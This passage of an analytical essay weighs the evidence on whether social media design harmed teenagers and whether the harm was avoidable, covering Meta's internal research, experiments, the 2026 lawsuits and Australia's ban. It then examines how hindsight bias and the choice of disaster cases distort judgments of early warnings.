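| Ranking posts to keep people engaged | The companies | Show posts in order of time, or rank them by what users say they value |
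| Admitting minors | The companies, within limits set by Congress | Check ages, or give teenagers a restricted version |
| Features such as endless scrolling, "like" counts and beauty filters | The companies | Remove them or switch them off by default |
| Weak law | Congress | Set a higher age limit, or make companies liable for harmful design |

In 1996, Congress passed Section 230, which protects companies from liability for what their users post. In 1998, it required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. Edward Markey, who wrote the House version of the 1998 law, wanted the limit to be 16, so a higher age was an option people seriously considered.

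Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006. Instagram showed posts in chronological order until 2016, several years after depression among American girls began to rise. Instagram's ranking therefore can't have started the rise, though it could have made it worse. Facebook, however, was already ranking posts when the rise began.

The claim has three parts that need separate evidence: that the apps harmed teenagers, that a different design would have harmed them less, and that a company could have kept that design while competing for users. Researchers have a lot of evidence about harm, although much of it comes from adults. They have less evidence about design, and most of it concerns politics. Their evidence about competition is only indirect.

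### Meta's internal research

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied from Facebook (now Meta). A 2019 slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The researchers had asked that question only of girls who said they had problems with body image. If 40% of girls had such problems (an invented figure), one in three of them would be about 13% of all girls. Most of the girls who answered said that Instagram made no difference or helped. Of the 12 problems the survey covered, body image was the only one where girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it worse than better.

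Another headline figure was that 13% of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts, and 6% of American ones, traced those thoughts to Instagram. Meta replied that these were about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed. Even 1% is a lot of people on an app with many millions of teenage users.

The bigger problem is that the surveys asked teenagers what caused their own feelings. A girl may know she feels worse after looking at Instagram, but she can't observe how she would have felt if neither she nor her friends had ever used it.

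According to a court filing unsealed in November 2025, Meta worked with the research firm Nielsen in 2020 on an internal experiment called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results, and one employee compared this to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Meta said it stopped the experiment because the method was flawed.

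The experiment is stronger evidence than the surveys because it changed what participants did. It also gave Meta a specific reason to investigate further. But publishing it would have added little to public knowledge, because economists outside the company had already reported similar results from a larger experiment. Exxon's climate research poses the same problem for the view that disclosure alone would have changed much.

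Other documents concern under-age users. At a trial in Los Angeles in 2026, lawyers showed jurors a Meta document with the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), another memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta knew it had under-age users and valued them, but they contain no estimate of how those children would have fared without Instagram.

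### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best-known natural experiment on the subject comes from Facebook's first two years. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread from college to college, so for a while some students had access and similar students elsewhere did not.

In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with more than 400,000 responses to a national survey of students' health. The researchers used difference-in-differences because the most selective colleges tended to get Facebook early.

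They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move the median student past about 3% of their peers, towards worse health. They estimated that the effect was about a fifth as large as that of losing a job. More students also said that poor mental health had damaged their academic work. The effects were larger among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus.

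This study is probably the best single piece of evidence that a social network harmed young people. Before Facebook arrived, mental health had not been worsening faster at the colleges that got it early than at the others. The study also measures what happens when a whole community joins at once, including any effect on students who did not sign up.

The evidence from Facebook's rollout is much less useful for judging design. During most of the rollout, Facebook had no news feed, no "like" button and no smartphone app. If that version made students unhappy by encouraging them to compare themselves with one another, removing the features that critics now blame might leave some of the harm in place. The students were also older than most of the teenagers in the current debate, and an app that people carry everywhere could easily have a larger effect than a website they visited on a computer.

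In a large American government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had suffered major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to about 23% in 2019. If mental health follows a bell curve and every girl's worsened by the same amount, that rise implies a shift of about 0.44 standard deviations. An effect of 0.085 standard deviations would account for roughly a fifth of that shift. The true fraction could be well above or below this, because the calculation applies a result about students in 2005 to younger girls using different products.

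### Paying people to stop

Randomised trials avoid most of the problems of comparing colleges. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections and compared them with people who kept using it. Those who stopped reported that their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they knew less about the news.

In 2025, Allcott and many co-authors published a much larger trial, conducted with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 election. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while the comparison group did so for only one.

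| Platform | Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.060 |
| Instagram | 0.041 |

These effects are small, and the participants were all adults. The largest effect of leaving Instagram was among women under 25, which fits the concern about teenage girls. But this finding comes from subgroups examined after the main analysis, so it needs confirmation.

But in a 2024 review of 27 experiments, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt replied that many of the experiments lasted a week or less, so participants might have been experiencing something like withdrawal, and that the longer ones did show a benefit. The 2025 trial supports them on this point, although its effects are smaller than their wider argument suggests.

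Participants in these trials also know whether they have given up social media. Someone who expects to feel better without Instagram may report feeling better for that reason alone, which would exaggerate the benefit. The trials could also understate the benefit, because someone who leaves while all their friends stay may miss invitations and jokes that they would not miss if the whole group had left.

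Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this second problem by asking American college students how much money they would want to deactivate an app for four weeks. On average they wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But the average student would have paid about $28 to have TikTok deactivated for everyone at their college, and about $10 for Instagram. Many students apparently use these apps mainly because others do. A trial that takes one person at a time off an app therefore can't show what a rule for everyone would achieve.

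Few trials involve teenagers. In a Canadian trial, 220 people aged 17 to 25 with symptoms of anxiety or depression either limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks or used it as usual. The group with the limit came to feel better about their weight and appearance. A daily limit is closer to a realistic policy than total abstinence, but people who volunteer for a limit may respond differently from those who have one imposed on them. In January 2026, British researchers announced a trial of time limits and a night-time curfew for several thousand schoolchildren aged 12 to 15 in Bradford.

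### Changing the feed

Deactivation trials compare using an app with not using it. To learn whether a different design would have done less harm, researchers have to change what people see while they continue to use the platform.

The largest such experiments also date from the 2020 election. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give about half of 23,391 Facebook users and half of 21,373 Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms than those with the usual ranked feed. Their political attitudes hardly changed, and they saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. The main results did not cover mental health.

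If time on the apps is harmful, the fall in use suggests that dropping engagement ranking would have helped. But no large experiment has tested this on teenagers, and the rise in untrustworthy posts shows that an alternative design can have its own drawbacks.

Smitha Milli and colleagues studied about 800 users of Twitter (now X) in 2023. They found that the platform's ranking showed people more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed would have. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but not the political ones. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger in the posts, but it also showed users more posts that supported their own side.

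In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed people's X feeds without the company's help. They built a browser extension that moved hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and they reported feeling less angry and sad. This is direct evidence that ranking affects emotions, but a change in reported sadness over ten days doesn't show that ranking causes clinical depression in young teenagers.

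Switching off a ranking program may also fail to undo its effects. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 X users to either a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the ranked feed moved people's political views to the right. Switching away from it had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following accounts they had found through it. Experiments that remove ranking for established users could therefore underestimate how different things would have been if the platform had never introduced it.

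Meta has tested the effect of at least one feature that teenagers complained about, by hiding the number of likes on posts in Project Daisy. In a 2020 presentation, which is among the documents Haugen copied, employees reported no change in overall measures of well-being. In the later lawsuits, however, the plaintiffs cited internal results suggesting that hiding likes made users less likely to feel worse about themselves. Both findings could be accurate, because hiding likes could reduce one unpleasant feeling without changing general well-being, but outsiders can't judge whether they are without the full data.

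Companies run experiments like Daisy constantly, so they probably hold the best evidence about design. Some of that evidence may become easier to study, because Meta agreed in an August 2026 settlement to fund an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it (Meta, 2026).

### Why researchers read the same trends differently

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge think that smartphones and social media are a main cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. They emphasise that depression and self-harm rose in the United States and several other English-speaking countries in the early 2010s, when most teenagers were getting smartphones, and that girls, who use social media more, suffered most. A study by Twenge, Haidt and colleagues found that loneliness at school rose in 36 of 37 countries between 2012 and 2018.

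Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replies that many things changed in the same years, and that studies following individual teenagers have mostly found small or mixed associations. She also thinks some of the association exists because unhappy teenagers turn to social media. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

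Part of the dispute is about how to measure a small effect. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. They noted that eating potatoes had an association of similar size. Haidt and Twenge objected that this analysis combined social media with television and computer games, and boys with girls. They found considerably stronger associations for girls' use of social media alone.

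A factor that explains a tiny share of the variation can also cause substantial harm. Suppose that a third of girls use social media heavily, that this raises their risk of depression from 10% to 15%, and that other girls' risk stays at 10%. Heavy use would explain only about 0.5% of the variation in who is depressed. Yet the overall rate would be 11.7% instead of 10%, so about 14% of cases would be avoidable. The potato comparison is therefore a poor guide to whether the harm matters. The example assumes that heavy use causes the extra depression, though, and an association isn't proof of that.

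International comparisons have not settled the matter. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski compared the spread of Facebook with well-being in 72 countries between 2008 and 2019, using survey answers from nearly a million people and Facebook's own user figures. They found no sign of widespread psychological harm. But the younger of their two age groups covered ages 15 to 34, so a decline among 14-year-old girls would not appear in their data.

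Changes in record-keeping also make the trends harder to interpret. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie found that new screening guidelines and diagnostic codes explained much of the rise in hospital visits for suicidal thoughts among young people in New Jersey. This weakens the evidence from hospitals but has less bearing on anonymous surveys, in which teenagers also reported more depression.

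The two camps also disagree about what to do under uncertainty. Haidt thinks delaying children's access has few downsides, so he needs only modest evidence to support it. Odgers worries that blaming phones will draw attention away from other causes, such as poverty and violence. The trends show that something went wrong in many countries at about the same time, but they are too crude for anyone to determine from them how much of it social media caused, or to distinguish the effects of one design from those of another.

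### The American trials of 2026

Courts have considered some of this evidence. Lawyers avoided Section 230 by suing over how the companies designed their products rather than what users posted.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury returned the first verdict in a case brought by an individual user. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. The jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70%. The companies' lawyers had cited records of abuse at home and pointed out that her therapist had never noted social media as a factor in her problems.

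The jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, not how she would have been without it. Removing a substantial factor can leave most of a harm in place. Jurors may also have been open to the claim from the start. During jury selection for a case against Meta in another court that August, no prospective juror would say that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children, according to Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial*. In June, the judge in Los Angeles refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies have appealed.

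The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. The New Mexico Department of Justice counts 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, or $375 million. After a second phase without a jury, a judge ordered Meta in August to pay another $567 million towards repairing the damage. He called Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of the state's teenage mental health crisis, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that the crisis's many other causes did not matter to the judge, because a company that creates a public nuisance has to deal with the harm it causes even if the people affected were already vulnerable.

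That is reasonable as law, but it means the ruling contains little about the avoidable share. It also doesn't restrict the most disputed choice, the design of Meta's algorithms. In *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026), the blogger Tim Green quotes a paragraph in which the judge grants no relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". The judge did order warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta has said it will appeal.

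The largest case went to federal trial in Oakland in August, over claims by four states that Meta had designed its apps to hook children and misled the public about the risks. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explains that eight jurors were to advise the judge, who would make the final ruling. In the second week, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states and territories without admitting wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* calculates that Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion, depending on what its rivals do. The settlement meant that no federal judge would publish a ruling weighing the evidence.

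Most of the other test cases, which courts chose from thousands of similar claims to find out how juries would respond, have also ended in settlements. In May, the companies settled the first case brought by a school district. In July, a plaintiff in another case dropped her claim against Meta after settling with the other companies. In November, Snap settled with two teenagers on the morning their trial was due to open. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson says the companies have decent defences, particularly because it is hard to prove that a specific feature harmed a specific person. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of an enormous verdict. If he is right, the settlements are better evidence of how the companies expect juries to decide than of whether their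 products caused harm.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia tried another alternative, restricting who can have an account instead of changing how the apps work. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts.

Early evaluations found that most children kept using the restricted platforms. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the ban and again three months after it began. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), 15–19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account and 9–29% reported using somebody else's. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, but often it only asked their age or relied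 on a photo.

Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. The oldest group is a natural comparison because the ban didn't apply to them. If use among 14- and 15-year-olds would also have risen without the ban, then the ban reduced it by more than the small fall suggests. But the sample is too small for this to be strong evidence.

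Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, surveyed more than 4,000 people and got similar results. The share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Yet most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often in March as they had before the ban, and parents knew less about what their children were doing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that eSafety blamed the companies for failing to introduce effective age checks. Children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, so they do not seem to have replaced social media with chatbots. The government defended the ban by comparing it to the minimum drinking age, which many teenagers also break.

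These studies measured whether the ban reduced use, so they provide almost no evidence about whether social media is harmful. Even a good study of mental health would be unlikely to detect an effect this early. Suppose giving up social media improves a teenager's mental health by 0.1 standard deviations, and the ban leads one in ten to give it up. The average improvement would be 0.01 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 157,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that, so a study of a few thousand that found no effect would not show that the apps are safe.

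The ban does weaken the argument that a higher age limit in 1998 would have kept younger teenagers off social media. If Congress had set the limit at 16 and left companies to ask users their age, many younger teenagers would probably have signed up anyway. A higher limit would have needed serious age checks, which were harder to build then. American privacy law still hinders these checks by restricting the data companies can collect from children under 13, even to find out their age.

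### Whether a company could have kept a safer design

Meta now argues that it can't protect teenagers on its own. When it announced the settlement, it said that teenagers who face limits on one app "simply move to another". This argument serves the company's interests, since it spreads the blame and acting on it would burden competitors, but independent evidence supports part of the claim. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, some people who lost Instagram's ranked feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected a claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly, partly because people switch to those two services when they can't use Facebook or Instagram.

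If a minute on either app is equally harmful, a safer design loses its whole benefit only when teenagers spend all the time it saves on another app. If the design cuts a teenager's time on Instagram by 60 minutes a day and 20 of those minutes go to TikTok, the teenager still spends 40 fewer minutes a day on the two apps. But the company risks losing those users permanently, and its safer design would then no longer protect them.

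Meta has sometimes accepted losses of this kind. In early 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that showing fewer viral videos had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%, and the company kept growing. The change did not necessarily make people safer. Facebook changed how it ranked posts that year to favour those from friends that prompted comments, and its own researchers later warned that this rewarded outrage.

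Meta hesitated, however, to make teenagers' accounts private. According to the court filing that described Project Mercury, Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 that these accounts be private by default, and its growth team estimated that this would lose it about 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Meta began making new accounts private for younger teenagers in 2021 and extended the protection to teenagers generally in 2024. The change didn't depend on rivals doing the same, and Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025, so it could almost certainly have afforded the change several years earlier. But private accounts mainly protect children from strangers, and there is little evidence that they would have prevented much depression.

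Meta's freedom to act probably shrank over time. TikTok became a serious competitor in the United States only after 2018. Earlier in the 2010s, Meta owned two of the largest social networks, although many teenagers also used Snapchat and YouTube. A safer design would have been easiest to sustain in those years, when the company had the least evidence of harm.

The settlement will test some of this. For five years, whatever its rivals do, Meta must limit teenagers to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram unless a parent lifts the limit. If the rivals accept similar terms, the limit becomes one hour on each app and lasts ten years. The two-hour limit may change little for a typical teenager, since American teenagers averaged just under an hour a day on Instagram in a 2023 Gallup survey. It could matter more for the heaviest users. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) note in *What's in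 Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that endless scrolling remains, and that teenagers and their parents decide whether to use a feed without personalised ranking.

Florida refused to join the settlement because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak. If Meta applies the new limits only in participating states, researchers could compare teenagers in Florida with those in neighbouring Georgia and Alabama before and after the change. They could find out whether the limits improve mental health and how much of the time teenagers stop spending on Meta's apps goes to TikTok. Florida has its own law restricting younger teenagers' accounts, which would complicate the comparison, and Meta could spoil it by introducing the limits everywhere.

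## How hindsight and the choice of cases distort the verdict

The Los Angeles jurors who found Meta and Google negligent already knew that the plaintiff had suffered. Anyone judging whether a past harm was avoidable also knows the outcome, which makes it look easier to foresee than it was. Historians and campaigners also tend to study warnings that came before disasters, so they seldom learn how many similar warnings came to nothing. Both biases tend to make harms look more avoidable than they were.

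### Fischhoff's experiments

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account described each side's advantages but left out the result. One group estimated the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence stating that one of these outcomes had happened, a different one for each group. They then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

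Students who didn't know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. The estimated chance of a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Knowledge of the actual war can't explain these increases, because three of the four endings given to students were false.

In follow-up experiments, Fischhoff told students who knew the result to answer as if they didn't, or as other students who didn't know it would. Their estimates were still too high. Knowing the result also changed which facts in the account they considered important.

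People misremember their own predictions too. Before President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. When the students later tried to recall their answers, most overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Psychologists have repeated these results many times. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a moderate average effect. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't. In 2021 Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated one of Fischhoff's original experiments with 890 people and found the bias again. They then told other people that the replication had worked, and those people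 thought its success had been more likely all along.

Using later knowledge is sometimes appropriate. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a doctor accused of missing a tumour on an X-ray. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray in which the tumour is obvious, testifies that the first should have spotted it. The later X-ray is useful for treating the patient now, but it is poor evidence of what the first doctor could have seen. The paper also reports that hindsight bias is stronger when the outcome fits into a better story. This is a problem for historians, because readers expect them to explain clearly how one event led to another.

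### The flood experiment

Courts have to judge decisions after something has gone wrong. To test how much this matters, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford students a case about a city with a new drawbridge. Ice or loose boats could jam under the bridge in winter and flood nearby property. The city could prevent this by paying an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river and raise the bridge. A flood would do about $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth the money only if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

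One group watched a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other two groups watched a trial with the same actors and nearly the same testimony. In the trial, the city had not hired the operator, a flood had damaged a bakery in the first winter, and its owner had sued. The judge told these jurors to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

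The judge gave one of the trial groups an extra warning that hindsight is always 20/20, and asked them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. The city's lawyer made a similar appeal.

| Group | People | Favoured the operator, or held the city liable |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing, before any flood | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Trial, after the flood | 26 | 15 (58%) |
| Trial, after the flood, with the warning | 25 | 14 (56%) |

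Twenty-four percent of those looking ahead wanted the precaution, while 57% of those looking back thought the city should have taken it. Jurors in the trials also gave higher estimates of the annual chance of a flood.

The testimony supported both sides. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, but had never risen as high as the new bridge. One retired inspector remembered boats breaking loose four or five times in 40 years, though he couldn't recall any particular occasion. With evidence this mixed, knowing about the flood was enough to raise many people's estimates above the 10% threshold.

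Some increase would have been reasonable if the question had been how dangerous the bridge really was. Suppose the city's engineers thought the annual chance was equally likely to be 5% or 15%, for an average estimate of 10%. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely under the higher figure, so after one they should give that figure a 75% chance, which raises their average estimate to 12.5%. But the judge had asked what the city should have concluded before the flood, when it didn't have that evidence.

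The experiment doesn't show which group judged the risk correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet appeared. In that case, the planning group could have been too relaxed and the jurors closer to the truth. Either way, a city could later be condemned for a decision it made carefully.

The participants were students who decided alone, without a jury's discussion. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame, whereas a planning hearing does not. The warning made almost no difference, but each trial group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a fall of 20 percentage points in the share who held the city liable.

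### How well the remedies work

Kamin and Rachlinski review earlier attempts to reduce hindsight bias. Urging people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers, and telling them about the bias did not work, but changing the task worked better.

#### Arguing for the other outcome

In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues asked neuropsychologists to diagnose a patient from a written case. Those who had to write down a reason each possible diagnosis might be correct showed less hindsight bias than those who did not. The warning in the flood experiment may have failed because the mock jurors only had to think about alternatives, and nobody checked whether they did.

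Asking people for too many alternative outcomes can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that people asked to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the real outcome had been likely. They found the list hard to write, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives. Someone judging a technological harm might therefore do better to write down two or three good reasons why a sensible person at the time would have expected no harm. Even then, Tetlock and Lebow's work on the Cuban missile crisis suggests that a vivid alternative can seem more plausible than it is.

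#### Hiding the outcome

Legal scholars David Wexler and Robert Schopp have suggested dividing trials so that jurors decide whether someone was negligent before they learn what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but jurors would still guess that something had gone wrong, because otherwise there would be no trial.

When radiologists at the Mayo Clinic went back to earlier X-rays of patients with one group of lung cancers, they could find about 90% of the tumours, even though the original readers had missed them. A fairer test of the original readers, which researchers are freer to run than courts, would mix the old X-rays with ordinary ones and give them to radiologists who did not know which patients had become ill.

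The same approach could work for products. A historian could give toxicologists the evidence that existed in some past year on a dozen unnamed chemicals, only some of which turned out to be dangerous, and ask which they would have kept off the market. Famous cases would be hard to disguise, because toxicologists would recognise a chemical like tetraethyl lead from its first few test results.

#### Using dated records

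Dated records solve the problem that Fischhoff and Beyth found, because a prediction in a 1922 letter stays the same even if its author later misremembers it to fit what happened. They are probably the most useful remedy for historians, but a reader who knows the outcome can still pick out the letters that predicted it.

Roberta Wohlstetter described this problem in her 1962 history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. American officials had many signs that an attack was coming, which looked obvious afterwards, but they were also receiving a mass of reports that pointed to other targets or to nothing at all. Similarly, a historian who wants to know how alarming the warnings about lead looked when they reached the Public Health Service in 1922 should also find out what else people were warning the service about that year, and how many of those warnings proved wrong.

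### Lists of disasters

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because the harm occurred, which leaves out the cases where it did not. The best-known collection of ignored warnings, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), has this weakness. It contains 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos, benzene and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Contributors had to identify when the first credible warning appeared, what governments and others did about it, what that cost, and the lessons.

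In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had sharp, jagged particles and was injuring the people who breathed it. The British government decided to ban the last common type in 1998, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain.

Regulatory delays of decades were normal. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* says that in many cases people had adequate information well before regulators took decisive action. It also identifies real surprises. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges and spray cans, had been in use for decades before anyone proposed, in 1974, a way they could destroy ozone. The conclusion to *Late lessons from early warnings* accepts that some of the costly results of inaction could not have been foreseen.

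The European Environment Agency openly stated that it had picked well-known hazards that scientists understood well enough to judge, and that most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about CFCs, had discovered the hole in the ozone layer. These authors knew their subjects extremely well, but because their own warnings had proved right, it was difficult for them to recreate other people's doubts.

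The editors knew that they had no cases of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, so they asked industry representatives to suggest some. They were referred to the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which contains about 25 examples. The editors invited the people who had recommended the list to submit the strongest half dozen, but they did not take up the offer.

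The European Environment Agency published a second collection, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2013, with chapters on subjects including leaded petrol, mercury and passive smoking. In the agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee writes that five of the 34 case studies in the two volumes describe precautionary action, such as France's 1984 ban on a toxic paint for boats. Most of the rest describe action that came late or not at all.

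These books are good evidence that governments can ignore a sound warning for a very long time. They also help explain why, since the same obstacles keep appearing, including company opposition and a lack of long-term monitoring. But the editors also use the cases to give advice on spotting future dangers. For example, they suggest treating a new artificial chemical as a possible danger if it lasts a long time and spreads widely. That is plausible, since such a chemical is hard to remove if it proves harmful. But testing how well this sign predicts harm would also require counting the long-lasting chemicals that did little damage.

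### Why a list of disasters can't show how often warnings are right

Suppose companies introduce 1,000 new products, and 20 turn out to be seriously harmful. Somebody warned early about 18 of those 20. A historian who writes a book about the 20 disasters will find that people ignored a good warning in 90% of them, and readers may conclude that early warnings are usually right.

Whether they are depends on the other 980 products, which are not in the book:

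| Harmless products that drew a warning | Total warnings | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36 | 50% |
| 102 | 120 | 15% |
| 342 | 360 | 5% |

The book about the 20 disasters would be the same in all three cases. The 90% is the share of disasters that were preceded by a warning, but a regulator who has just received a warning needs to know how likely it is that a disaster will follow.

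A warning can be useful even if it is probably wrong. In the middle row, 2% of all products are harmful, compared with 15% of those that drew a warning. Only two of the 880 products without a warning are harmful, or about 0.2%, so a regulator with few staff should start with the 120 products that drew warnings.

Whether to do more than investigate depends on cost. A precaution that would prevent the whole harm and costs a tenth as much as the harm is worth taking when the chance of harm is above 10%, as with the drawbridge operator. Acting on every warning would therefore make sense in the first two rows, but not in the third.

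### The search for false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tried to supply the missing cases for the 2013 volume, building on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and found 88 cases that someone had described as needless alarm or regulation.

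A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The search for that evidence started with reviews by international bodies, then moved to national reviews, and then to individual studies.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests |
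| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics of regulation overlooked radioactive waste |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

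Two of the four remaining cases were restrictions on a product. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that it does so by a process that does not seem to occur in people. American regulators were also slow to allow irradiated food, which proved safe to eat. The other two cases were government precautions against disease. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a disease returned and ruined the crop, and in 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

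Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings that proved right. Of the 88 examples given by critics of regulation, four met a strict definition of a false positive. This is good evidence that the critics exaggerate, since they had dismissed global warming and the link between passive smoking and lung cancer as false alarms. It doesn't show that precautions are rarely mistaken, because the critics chose the examples. A study of how often precautions are unnecessary would have to start with all the precautions that governments took in some period.

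The definition also leaves out mistakes that many people would call false alarms. The MMR vaccine scare led many British parents to refuse the vaccine for their children, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. If every case in the "jury is still out" and unregulated groups proved to be a false alarm, the total would rise from 4 to 47. The actual total is certainly lower, because the unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

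Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised the earlier version of the study for labelling uncertain risks as real. He argued that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes, so its criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. The final list gives his criticism some support because it includes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate among the real risks, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe.

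Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that people could check. The evidence on mobile phones, one of their main examples, has already changed. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that the phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

Proven false alarms are also rare because it is hard to gather evidence that a product is safe once people have stopped using it. Saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label, so researchers could go on studying the people who consumed it. The United States banned another sweetener, cyclamate, in 1969, and Hansen and Tickner still class it as undecided, even though many other countries allow it.

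#### Starting from the warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample for this purpose. It consisted of 31 public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971, which Edward Lawless had collected before the outcomes of many of them were known. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings (about 58%) valid and 13 mistaken.

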